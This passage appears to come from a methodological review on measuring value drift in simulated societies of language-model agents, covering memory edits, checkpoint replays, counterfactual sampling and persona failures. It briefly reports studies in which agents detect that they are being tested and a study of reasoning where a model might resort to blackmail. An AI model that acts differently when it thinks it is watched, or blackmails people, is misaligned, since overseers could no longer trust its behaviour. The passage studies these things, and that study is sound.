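The experimenters ran each condition once and report no significance test. A simple test that treats the purchases as independent gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.31, so the gain in purchases could be due to chance. The fall in page turning is much more convincing because it is large, appears with both agents, and is the change one would expect from deleting that text. A value study can likewise state in advance which probe questions a note should affect. For example, deleting a note about a theft should change the answers about trusting neighbours but not the answers about caring for the old.

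The shop experiment did not test the effect of deleting one of the other seven procedures instead. Any deletion shortens the prompt and gives the remaining entries more weight, and the experimenters had picked an entry that looked harmful. Meng and colleagues include a similar comparison in their method. They make three kinds of altered copy from one saved memory: one with the relevant fact updated, one with it deleted, and one with an unrelated fact changed. Changing the unrelated fact should not affect the answer. If it does, the system is sensitive to editing itself.

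For the village, one edit could put in a note that Maria lent the water on day 3, another could remove any note about that day, and the third could change a note about the price of bread. The experimenter should then check what the harness actually puts in the prompt, because a search can still return a deleted entry. Meng and colleagues treat this as a separate failure to test for.

A deleted note can also keep affecting the agent through reflections based on it. If Maria's refusal led to a reflection about putting her household first, deleting the refusal leaves the reflection in place, and the score may not change. If the harness records which notes each reflection drew on, the experimenter can delete the note along with every reflection derived from it. The opposite test is to insert the single note into the memory of an idle villager. If deleting the note makes no difference but inserting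 it lowers the score, the note can have an effect on its own, but other notes in the original memory duplicate that effect.

A month of village life can leave hundreds of notes, and testing each one separately would make several seem to matter by chance. It is more efficient to delete a whole day's notes at a time, split the notes from the days that matter into smaller groups, and confirm the final candidate on rationed villages not used in the search.

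### Overworked agents and the notes they left

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) passed notes about working conditions from agent to agent and measured political attitudes, which are closer to values than shopping or flattery. The study appeared on the newsletter platform Substack. In Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), Imas says they didn't wait for a journal because the models are obsolete by the time a journal article appears. ThePrint describes the results as pending publication.

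The main experiment had 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the experimenters ran it three times over with Sonnet. The prompt told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four, with the job of summarising a technical document according to strict rules. The experimenters varied four working conditions independently:

| Working condition | Versions |
|---|---|
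| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no explanation |
| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a system that a human operates |
| Manager | Respectful or curt |
| Stakes | No consequences mentioned, or a warning that weak workers might be "shut down and replaced" |

That makes 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, every agent answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7 about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI systems.

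Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system. Support for the statement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most. Pay and the manager's tone made no big difference, which surprised the experimenters. The effect on legitimacy was largest in Sonnet, with a Cohen's d of −0.6, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart. After repetitive work, Sonnet also gave more support to redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI models, and was more critical of inequality. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these further changes.

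The raw shifts are small. Hall and colleagues put them at roughly 2 to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Shifts that small can produce a d of 0.6 only if the agents' answers vary little from session to session. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 points, the standard deviation was about 0.5. The convention of calling 0.6 a medium to large effect comes from research on people, who differ from one another far more than repeated sessions of one model are likely to. The raw shift is a better guide to how far the attitudes moved, and a shift of 0.3 points doesn't necessarily move the average from disagreement to agreement.

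Six attitudes, four working conditions and three models give 72 comparisons, and three or four of these would pass the usual 5% threshold even if nothing had any effect. Chance is a poor explanation for the legitimacy result, because it appeared in more than one model and because, according to Infobae, Nguyen had suggested overwork as a cause before the team designed the experiment. The four other effects, which appeared only in Sonnet, are less secure and are credible only if they recur in each of its three runs.

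Repetitive work was more tedious than light work, but it also made the conversation longer, with five or six unexplained rejections instead of a quick acceptance. Length alone can change a model's answers. An extra condition with the same number of rounds but helpful feedback would separate the effect of repeated revision from the effect of arbitrary rejection.

The follow-up had 320 sessions, and the experimenters call it preliminary. Agents went through the same conditions and then wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves in a different setting. New agents received these notes and did only light work. Those who received notes from agents that had done repetitive work expressed more radical attitudes on average, though the notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions.

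This is a partial exchange because it transfers only the agent's own commentary. It avoids the problem of length because all the readers had the same short, pleasant task. But since every reader did light work, the experiment fills only one row of the table of memories and hosts. It can't show whether the notes would have a stronger effect on an agent that was also facing repeated rejection. It also can't separate the effect of the rejections from the effect of the writer's interpretation of them, which would require another group of readers who received a plain log of the session.

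Agents in real use often leave notes for later sessions, so asking for a note is realistic. But the wording of the request may have enlarged the effect. The writers were asked for "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized during this session", which encourages general lessons about work more than tips on the summarising rules. Both groups of writers had the same instruction, so the wording can't by itself explain the difference between their readers. Asking only for advice on the task would show how much of the effect remains.

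If several agents read the same note, the unit of analysis is the note, just as it is the village in a simulated society. This means 320 sessions may provide far fewer than 320 independent observations.

Some of the agents' writing showed clear signs that they knew they were in a study. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that agents in the group's other experiments sometimes detect a test too. This awareness would distort the comparison mainly if it were more common in some conditions than in others. It may have been more common in the repetitive arm, because a manager who rejects adequate work six times in the same words looks more like an experiment than one who accepts it. A commenter on Imas's post about the study suggests that the combination of an apparent experiment and a survey might push the answers towards or away from Marxist views. Counting the signs of suspicion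 in each condition, separately for writer and reader agents, would show whether suspicion differed between conditions.

### Notes that act as instructions

The study opens with a note by Gemini 3 Pro that includes the words "remember the feeling of having no voice" and advice to look for means of recourse in any new job. An agent that reads the note and then complains about having no voice at work may simply be following that advice. In that case, the transfer shows only that the model follows text in its prompt, which is already known.

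Varying how openly the notes express a value helps tell these cases apart. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) does this for political leanings in a test of which publishers an agent cites. Its nine short memories range from a statement that the user is a Republican or a Democrat, through occupations that lean one way, such as college professor or real estate broker, to a placebo saying that the user keeps a houseplant. A tenth condition has no memory. A village version might range from "Each household should look after itself", through "I refused my neighbour water" and "The tank is a quarter full", to a note about a heron on the roof. If only the first note lowers the host's score, the exchange has worked like a persona prompt placed in the memory, and the change may be only role-play.

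Deleting every statement of value before the exchange would be too strict, because writing such statements may be how rationing changes an agent. A better control is for the experimenter to write "Each household should look after itself" into the memory of an idle villager, who has not experienced rationing. If this lowers the score as much as Maria's own reflection does, the sentence has the same effect regardless of who wrote it or why. The experimenter would then need to test whether rationing makes villagers write such sentences more often, by counting them in the rationed and idle worlds.

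### Details that clash with the host

Exchanges between different characters can instead hide an effect. If Tomas has no children but his new memory often mentions Maria's daughter, the model may treat the notes as someone else's. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, text labelled as someone else's had much less influence. A small effect in Tomas could therefore mean that his character resists the influence of the shortage, or only that the model didn't treat the notes as his.

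Contradictions between a memory and the host's situation are harder to avoid. Exchanging Maria's two memories creates one, because a note from day 29 says the tank is almost dry while the prompt says it is full. Telling both hosts that a new supply arrived or ran out overnight would make the contradiction less glaring, but that event could also affect their answers.

Replacing names and family details from a fixed list is safer than asking a model to rewrite the notes, which can also change their tone. The experimenter should make the same kind of replacement in a copy of the agent that keeps its own memories, for example by renaming Maria in her notes and persona prompt. If her score then moves from 58 to 61, the editing accounts for those three points, because no memories were exchanged.

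## Replaying a run with one event changed

Exchanging and deleting notes shows only what an agent's memories do once they exist. To learn how the month would have gone if one of the events behind those notes had been different, the experimenter can replay the run with that event changed. Suppose that on day 12 the event engine has a thief take the water Maria had saved. By day 30 her support for sharing has fallen further than anyone else's, and the theft looks like the cause. To test this, the experimenter returns the village to the morning of day 12, removes the theft and reruns the remaining days.

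### The procedure

1. Run the village and save a checkpoint at the start of every day.
2. Before any replay, choose the event, the change to make and the days for probing.
3. Load the day 12 checkpoint into several separate copies of the village, called branches. Change the event in half of them. The others, with nothing changed, are the unaltered replays.
4. Resume every branch with the same model and settings, and run it to day 30.
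5. On the chosen days, such as 13, 20 and 30, copy each agent and give the copy the value probe.
6. Subtract the average score in the unaltered replays from the average score in the altered branches.
7. Repeat from checkpoints in other worlds where the same event took place.

The probing days need to be fixed because the edit can change when agents reflect, so a probe timed to follow the next reflection could fall on different days in the two groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested at set intervals in *PATH-Bench*, which measured how past tasks affect an agent's later performance. They gave the agent the same test task each time and did not let the test update its memory.

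Step 6 uses the unaltered replays as the baseline rather than the original run, which is a single draw that the experimenter may have picked for its outcome. Suppose Maria's score fell by 20 points in the original run, partly through bad luck that a replay won't repeat. The score might fall by an average of 12 points in the unaltered replays and 11 in the replays without the theft. Removing the theft then seems to reduce the fall by nine points compared with the original run, but by only one point compared with the unaltered replays.

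Outcomes can change a great deal in a rerun with no edit. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that carry out tasks on websites, and measured success rather than values. It repeated 54 successful runs three times each at temperature 0 with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Of 536 failed runs, 6.9% succeeded at least once in three unguided attempts. A developer who changed the prompt and then saw a success could easily credit the change when the success was due to chance.

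*ReplayRCA* (2026) calls its unaltered replay a "paired placebo". This replay repeats the agent's original action at the same step, using the same software that inserts a replacement action in the altered replay. Any side effect of restoring the run therefore appears in both replays and should cancel when their results are subtracted. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds another branch, where the experimenter makes the change and then undoes it. In the village, this would mean deleting the theft and putting it back with the same editing tool. If that branch differs from the unaltered replays by more than chance would explain, the tool is changing something besides the theft.

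### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint needs more than each agent's memories. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for exploring policy simulations, saves each agent's position, state, decisions and messages after every round. To resume a run exactly, it also saves the full prompt histories, the agents' current targets and counts of what each agent has been exposed to. A village checkpoint would need the importance total that triggers the next reflection, any undelivered messages and the state of the random number generator.

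It is easy to forget to save the random number generator's position in its sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found this omission in their own checkpoints, as they report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used a test environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed program so that the model couldn't cause any differences. They then restored 24 checkpoints and compared each restored run with the one that had continued uninterrupted. The checkpoints were identical byte for byte, yet 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged at a 20% failure rate. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position too, every restored run matched.

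Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed agreed in all 24 cases because they had all resumed from the same wrong position. In a village, five such replays would share the same weather and random accidents, so they would understate how much chance can change the outcome. The experimenter should therefore compare at least one restored run with an uninterrupted one, step by step. Comparing only the final results isn't enough, because the program in these tests kept retrying until it succeeded, so the final grade never changed.

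Restoring a saved state can also fail without an error message. In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the version in its working memory.

An experimenter can avoid checkpoints by rebuilding the run from its log. Luan and colleagues restart the system from the beginning. Each time it calls the model or a tool, their software checks that the request matches the log and returns the recorded reply. At the point of the edit, the software switches to live replies. This method reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for full reruns, and its advantage grew with the length of the recorded part. The remaining differences arose mainly after the switch. In one case, a web service that had answered normally in the original run rejected the replay because it sent too many requests. Because the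 method needs only the recorded text, it also works with models that run on a company's servers.

### Choosing the edit

Different edits answer different questions about the same theft.

| Edit | What the comparison with unaltered replays measures |
|---|---|
| Delete the theft | A theft against a day without one |
| Reverse it, so that someone leaves Maria extra water | A theft against a gift |
| Change the victim to Tomas | Being robbed against living near someone who was |
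| Move it to day 25 | An early theft against a late one |
| Reword the report of it | The wording alone |

Deleting the theft also removes a memorable event, so the agents may reflect less often. Replacing it with an unrelated event of the same importance score, such as a surprise visit, keeps the number of reflections closer to the original run's. Reversing the theft, so that it becomes a gift, gives a larger contrast, but a gap of ten points could mean that theft lowers support for sharing, that gifts raise it, or both. Changing the victim from Maria to Tomas may shift the effect to him without changing the village average, so the experimenter has to compare their individual scores.

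Pakhomov and Nijkamp's list of edits also includes changing the source of a piece of information but not its wording. For example, Maria could see the theft herself in one branch and hear about it from a neighbour in another.

An event imposed by the engine is easier to edit than something the model wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced single sentences in a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model mostly had almost no effect, because the model often ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacements had much larger effects when the experimenters generated them by resampling that step from the same model.

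If the event is Maria's own refusal to lend water on day 3, replacing it with a handwritten scene of generosity may therefore understate how much the refusal mattered. The experimenter can instead rerun that step until the model has Maria lend the water, and branch from there. That reply may contain other changes, such as a promise to help again, so it is better to branch from several different replies than from one.

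Every record of the event also has to be consistent after the edit. If the edit removes the theft from Maria's notes but her barrel is still empty and a neighbour still remembers the thief, the replay tests her reaction to a contradiction rather than the effect of the theft.

### Fixed and live continuations

After the edit, the experimenter can let the village run live or hold the rest of the month fixed. If the village runs live, the agents respond to the changed event and to one another's responses. Without the theft, Maria may not accuse Tomas on day 14, and Tomas may keep sharing. The difference between the live runs and the unaltered replays is the total effect of the theft, including all the later events it caused.

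In a fixed continuation, the experimenter takes the full record of an unaltered replay and changes only the entry for the theft, without having any agent act again. Maria then answers the probe with the edited record as her memory. The difference between these answers and the ones she gives with the unedited record is the direct effect of the theft on her answers, with all later events held fixed.

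Suppose Maria scores 48 in the unaltered replays, 51 when only the theft entry changes, and 58 when the village runs live without the theft. The total effect of the theft is then −10 points, and the direct effect is −3. The other seven points were lost through later events, such as the accusation and the quarrel. This split is approximate because the theft entry might have a different effect if the rest of the month's record were calmer.

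In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in fictional census records written by a model. They changed a person's sex and had the model write the income again. For the direct effect, they kept the attributes between sex and income unchanged, such as marital status and occupation. For the total effect, they let the model rewrite those too, and the changes in income varied more.

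A fixed record may stop making sense after the edit. If Maria accuses Tomas on day 14 of a theft that no longer happened, her history contradicts itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if an event also changed the world, pairing a corrected history with the damaged world creates a combination that might never arise in a real run. Deleting every later mention of the theft would make Maria's history consistent, but it would also remove part of what the experimenter wants to hold fixed. Fixed continuations therefore suit events that later records rarely mention. For a theft that the village discussed for two weeks, the live continuation is more trustworthy.

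### The Werewolf replays

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale experiment of this kind, although it measured votes and trust rather than values. The agents played Werewolf, a hidden-role game, with seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three ordinary villagers. Each day, the players talk and vote to eliminate someone. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, the seer checks one player's identity and the guard protects someone.

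Li and colleagues tested whether a player's style of speech affects how others treat that player. In their harness, the model first writes each message as a structured statement, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1, and then puts it into ordinary English. This let them rewrite the English without changing the statement. They made a version in plainer language, a neutral paraphrase, and a version with a richer vocabulary. Automatic rules and another model checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning. If a rewrite failed these checks twice, the harness delivered the original wording, which happened with about 1% of these rewrites.

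Li and colleagues played 30 games once and saved a checkpoint at the start of each day. For each day, they rewrote the messages of every living player, one player at a time, which gave 289 combinations of player and day. They replayed each combination once in each of the three styles and twice with nothing changed, for 1,445 replays. An experiment on politeness added another 2,890. All 4,335 replays cost about $195 in model fees, or less than five cents each.

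To reduce noise, the harness stored the model's replies up to the speaker's first rewritten message and reused them in every replay of that day, so the replays could differ only from that message onward. In the unaltered replays, the model also generated new replies from that point, so these replays measured how much the rest of the day varies by chance.

The table shows how often the other players' votes and the night-time choices differed from those on the original day. Each figure for a rewritten version is the rate in the unaltered replays plus the published difference.

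| Replay | Votes changed | Night actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Plainer language | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Richer vocabulary | 16.0% | 11.8% |

Without the unaltered replays, a researcher might have reported that plainer language changed one vote in six, even though nearly all of those changes would have been due to chance.

Plainer language changed more votes than the neutral paraphrase did, by 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 7.3, p = 0.020). That result alone would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li and colleagues made 15 comparisons, covering five pairs of conditions and three outcomes. If no style had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

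They used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14, and so on. Once one corrected value is above 0.05, that result and all those after it fail. The smallest p-value, 0.009, came from comparing richer vocabulary with the neutral paraphrase. It becomes about 0.13 after correction, so no result passes. The 4.2-point effect had the second-smallest p-value, which rises to 0.28.

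The unaltered replays give another reason for doubt. Compared with those replays, the share of votes that changed was 2.1 points higher with plainer language and 2.1 points lower with the neutral paraphrase. Half of the 4.2-point gap therefore comes from the paraphrased replays matching the original day more closely than the unaltered ones did, which is hard to explain except by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may react to any change of style, and say this needs a separate test.

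Their main measures count changes without regard to direction, so they could miss a small shift in one direction. In the politeness experiment, friendlier wording appeared to lower village-side players' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.012, uncorrected). The average size of the changes in trust, ignoring direction, was barely affected, because ratings already shifted by 0.62 points in the unaltered replays.

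Rewording statements without changing their meaning was also hard. When the rewriter made statements indirect, both researchers judged the meaning intact in only 8% of cases, and Li and colleagues dropped that style. Across all the politeness rewrites, the two researchers' agreement about meaning was little better than chance.

Each Werewolf replay lasted one day. In a replay of the village from day 12 to day 30, random differences can compound for 18 days, so unaltered replays are likely to differ much more than they did in Werewolf.

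### What this same run would have done

A live replay samples the model's outputs again after the edit. Averaging over many replays estimates how removing the theft changes what tends to happen from day 12 onward. But live replays can't show whether the theft caused a particular event in the original run. Suppose Maria refused to lend her neighbour water on day 14 of that run. If she lends it in a replay without the theft, the difference could come from the new random sampling rather than from removing the theft.

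*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. Intervening means changing something and observing new outcomes, while a counterfactual is how an outcome that has already occurred would have differed after a change, with the randomness behind it held constant.

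For a single token, the experimenter can hold luck constant with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The model gives each possible token t a probability pₜ. The sampler draws a random number uₜ between 0 and 1 for each token and converts it to noise:

gₜ = −log(−log uₜ)

It then picks the token for which this sum is largest:

log pₜ + gₜ

This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability pₜ, so the text has the same distribution as ordinary samples from the model. All the randomness comes from the noise, which the harness can record. After the edit, the model calculates new probabilities and the sampler combines them with the recorded noise.

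Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Here, the tokens represent Maria's choice to lend or refuse. Her probability of lending is 0.6 with the theft and 0.7 without it. The recorded noise value is invented.

| | Lend | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded noise | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability with the theft | −0.51 | −0.92 |
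| Sum with the theft | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Log-probability without the theft | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Sum without the theft | −0.06 | −0.70 |

Maria lends the water in both cases. If she lent it in the original run, she must also lend it in a replay with the same noise, because removing the theft raises the sum for lending and lowers the sum for refusing. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability, which means that the replay picks the original token unless another token's sum has risen relative to it.

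If Maria refused in the original run, the answer depends on how narrow the result was. Refusals have to fall from 40% of runs to 30%, and no lending run can switch, so a quarter of the refusals must become loans. Drawing new noise gives quite different answers about the individual run:

| Original choice | Chance of lending without the theft, new noise | Chance of lending without the theft, recorded noise |
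|---|---|---|
| Lent | 70% | 100% |
| Refused | 70% | 25% |

Lending rises from 60% to 70% overall under both methods. They therefore give the same estimate of the theft's average effect, but different results for what would have happened in a given run.

The answer for a given run also depends on the sampling method. Suppose a sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and has Maria lend if it is below 0.6. After the edit, it lists the options in the opposite order and has her refuse if the number is below 0.3. The probabilities are correct both times, but if the replay reuses the same number, half of the runs in which she lent would switch to refusing. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two mechanisms can agree on the effect of every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. If the original run used Gumbel-max sampling, Gumbel-max counterfactuals are true of that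 program, but another sampler with the same model could give different ones.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the noise when they need it, so they don't have to store a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. If nobody saved the state, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can draw noise that fits the observed text, but this gives a range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise to produce altered versions of students' writing.

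### When the texts diverge

In a test on two small open models, Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in a reply and had the model write the rest again. The new text stayed closer to the original when the model reused the recorded noise than when it used new noise, but it still diverged. In one story, they changed only a ship captain's name, from Lyra to Maeve. With the recorded noise, the opening stayed the same word for word, but the plot later changed, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love while Lyra ended up alone.

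A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Let D be the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. In Maria's choice, D is 0.1. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives (1 − D)/(1 + D) as a lower limit on the chance that shared noise picks the same token, and no method can raise that chance above 1 − D. If the edit changes the probabilities by only D = 0.01 at each step, the chance that a 100-token reply stays identical is between 14% and 37%.

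Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so its probabilities move further from those in the original run. The noise also stops matching the same words. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) assigns one set of noise values to each position in a reply. If the new reply has one extra word near the start, every later word gets the noise that the next word had in the original. By day 13, agents in a village without a theft may have conversations that never took place in the original run, and there is no recorded noise for them.

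### Counterfactuals about meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that reusing the recorded noise can mislead even when the replies line up. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. The noise favours the token "2" again, so a cautious agent appears to act recklessly.

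They propose to carry over the meaning of the action instead of its tokens. Each action gets a label, such as cautious or brave, and the method has three steps:

1. From the observed label and the original situation, infer the noise that could have produced that label.
2. Apply this noise to the new situation to find which labels are likely there.
3. Sample actions from the model in the new situation, giving more weight to those that fit the likely labels.

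Having seen the agent hide from the bear, the method makes it more likely to avoid the lion, whatever number that option has.

Pona and colleagues tested this on short biographies. They altered the internal workings of GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, so that its biographies described women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token noise. Some of that advantage comes from the method's design, since it uses the profession as its label and tries to preserve it.

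If Maria's actions are labelled "generous" or "selfish", the method assumes that a generous act in one history makes a generous act more likely in the other. Her values would then look stable in individual runs partly because of the choice of label. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging over the noise gives the ordinary effect of the intervention, so this problem doesn't affect the village average. For a single run, the experimenter should choose a label that doesn't already contain the value under study.

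Their method needs only samples from the model, so it can work with closed models. Methods that reuse recorded token noise usually can't, because they require the probability of every possible token and control over the sampler. Companies that serve closed models mostly return finished text, at best with probabilities for a few likely tokens. Some services accept a seed, but that may not be enough. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, none of the four replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Using an open model solves the problem, but the result then applies to that model and not the closed one.

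A replay also has to reproduce the harness's random draws. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile phone network. They reused the agent's recorded token noise and inferred the network's random conditions from what happened in the original run. Their predictions of data speeds under a different instruction had about half the average error of predictions from a fresh run (0.15 against 0.28). A village's event engine is a program, so the experimenter can record its random draws instead of inferring them.

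### Pairing runs to reduce noise

Even when shared luck can't settle what one run would have done, it can make an average effect easier to measure. If the villages with and without the theft share some of their luck, part of it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

Var = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the world averages with and without the theft, and ρ is the correlation between the two members of a pair. With nine pairs and both standard deviations at 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points when ρ = 0, 1.00 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.45 when ρ = 0.9.

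*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured how much pairing seeds helps in a simulated economy. The government and 100 households learn by trial and error without language models, and the outcomes are economic. Sharma ran the economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome.

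When the government aimed for both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. When the variances are equal, pairing gives the same precision as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired runs. That factor is about 3 for the lowest of these correlations and over 100 for the highest. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax systems the government settles on, and that the basic income only adjusts the details.

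A village of language-model agents may not behave like this. Sharma notes that pairing helps less when the seed doesn't control the main sources of chance, and a seed in the harness doesn't control a model on a company's servers. Even the draws it does control can stop matching between the two runs. An ordinary generator produces numbers in sequence, so if the theft used one number to pick a barrel, deleting the theft shifts every later number to a different use. The number that determined whether it rained on day 13 now determines who falls ill. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that paired runs of disease models quickly stop varying together after the first such difference.

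*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) solves this by calculating each random number from a label for the event that needs it, such as "rain, day 13". Deleting the theft then leaves the weather and accidents the same in both branches, though the agents' words can still differ.

Branching from a checkpoint creates pairs even when the model's sampling can't be controlled, because both branches share the same first 11 days. If the history before day 12 accounts for 60% of the variance in the final averages, and the theft shifts every world by a similar amount, the correlation between branches (ρ) is about 0.6. The variance of the difference is then 60% lower than it would be with unpaired worlds, so the study needs fewer than half as many worlds.

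Pairing can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose the villages with the most trusting agents score highest without a theft, but those agents feel so betrayed by a theft that their villages score lowest with one. The correlation ρ is then negative, and the paired difference varies more than a difference between unrelated villages. Researchers can estimate ρ before the main experiment by running a pilot study with several checkpoints.

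Replaying one checkpoint many times gives a precise estimate of the changed event's effect, but only for that village's history. The analysis therefore still needs one difference between replays with and without the change from each of several worlds.

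## Separating experience from persona prompts

Replays can show that the theft lowered Maria's score, but the model played Maria from the same persona prompt in every branch. Using a persona prompt can lead to results that look like drift in three ways. The agent may never adopt the persona, so its answers don't match the assigned values even on the first day. It may adopt the persona and then slide back to the model's default character. Or it may stay in character and act out the change people would expect in someone with that history.

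### Personas that never take hold

Atif and colleagues drew roughly 1,200 personas from the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs. Each persona had a high, medium or low position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The harness added a short biography and a randomly chosen style of argument to each persona. The agents then held about 4,000 conversations in pairs, roughly six per agent, on 15 topics such as unemployment benefits. A judging model placed each agent on both scales twice, once using what the agent said in its first two conversations and once using everything it said.

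| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Same, counting "balanced" as a match | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

Comparing final values with assigned ones would count all the early failures to follow the persona prompts as drift. The prompts placed 10.3% of agents in the corner that combines traditional and survival values. At the end, the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's agents there, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. So few agents moved after their first two conversations that most of the gap must have been there already, even though it looks like a society turning to tradition and security through debate.

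Researchers therefore have to measure drift from the values an agent first expresses. Suppose Tomas's prompt describes a hard bargainer who should score 40 for sharing, but his first answers give 70 and his last give 58. He has become 12 points less generous since his first answers, though a comparison with the assigned value would show him as 18 points more generous. *SPASM* (2026) uses an agent's first answers as the baseline. The agent answers fixed questions before the conversation begins, then answers them again in separate calls that don't affect the conversation.

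Atif and colleagues took their baseline later, after two conversations of about ten turns each, so they could not detect change during those conversations. Their final rating covers the whole history, including those first two conversations, which make up about a third of it. Both choices make drift look smaller. The judge also produced the two ratings in a single reply with the persona's details in view, which may have made them more similar. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human raters was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The contrast between frequent early failure and rare later drift is large enough to remain after some correction for these problems, but the percentages are rough.

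Two parts of the harness could also affect the measured drift. The summaries in each agent's later prompts rate the effect on its values from "strong reinforcement" to "strong shift", so an agent could read that its values are shifting and answer accordingly. The main prompt discourages drift by reminding the agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement. Every arm included both texts, so nobody knows how much drift the summaries created or the reminder prevented.

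Agents instructed to argue persuasively had 3.3 to 5.0 times the odds of failing, depending on the model, perhaps because trying to persuade competes with the assigned values. Biographies seem to compete with them too. When the prompt contained only the values, without demographic details, strict success rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used 82 personas with a different mix of values, which may account for some of the improvement. Later drift was slightly higher than in the main experiment, at 3.7 to 8.5%, but that is only three to seven of the 82 agents.

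The experiment had no condition without personas. Many of the topics concern wages, prices and benefits, which could lead any speaker to talk about economic security, so the clustering in the survival corner may come from the topics, the models' defaults or both.

Researchers can catch many persona prompt failures before the simulation starts. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) first scored how well different prompts could set ten basic values. The average score in English was 0.77 for Gemini and 0.63 for GPT, and in Japanese it was 0.58 for Gemini and 0.49 for GPT. Gemini did better with prompts that addressed it as "you", while GPT did better with prompts in the third person. The main experiment used only the best combination of model and prompt.

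Any such screening has to happen before the events. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters from 40 stories, interviewed the characters at five points and excluded those whose persona had faded. That suited a study of what a persona contributes while it is present, but in a study of drift the same rule could exclude the villagers whom rationing had changed most.

### Sliding back to the default character

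Other personas affect a model at first and then fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. They also ran the same models without a persona. At ten points, they copied each conversation and asked test questions in the copies.

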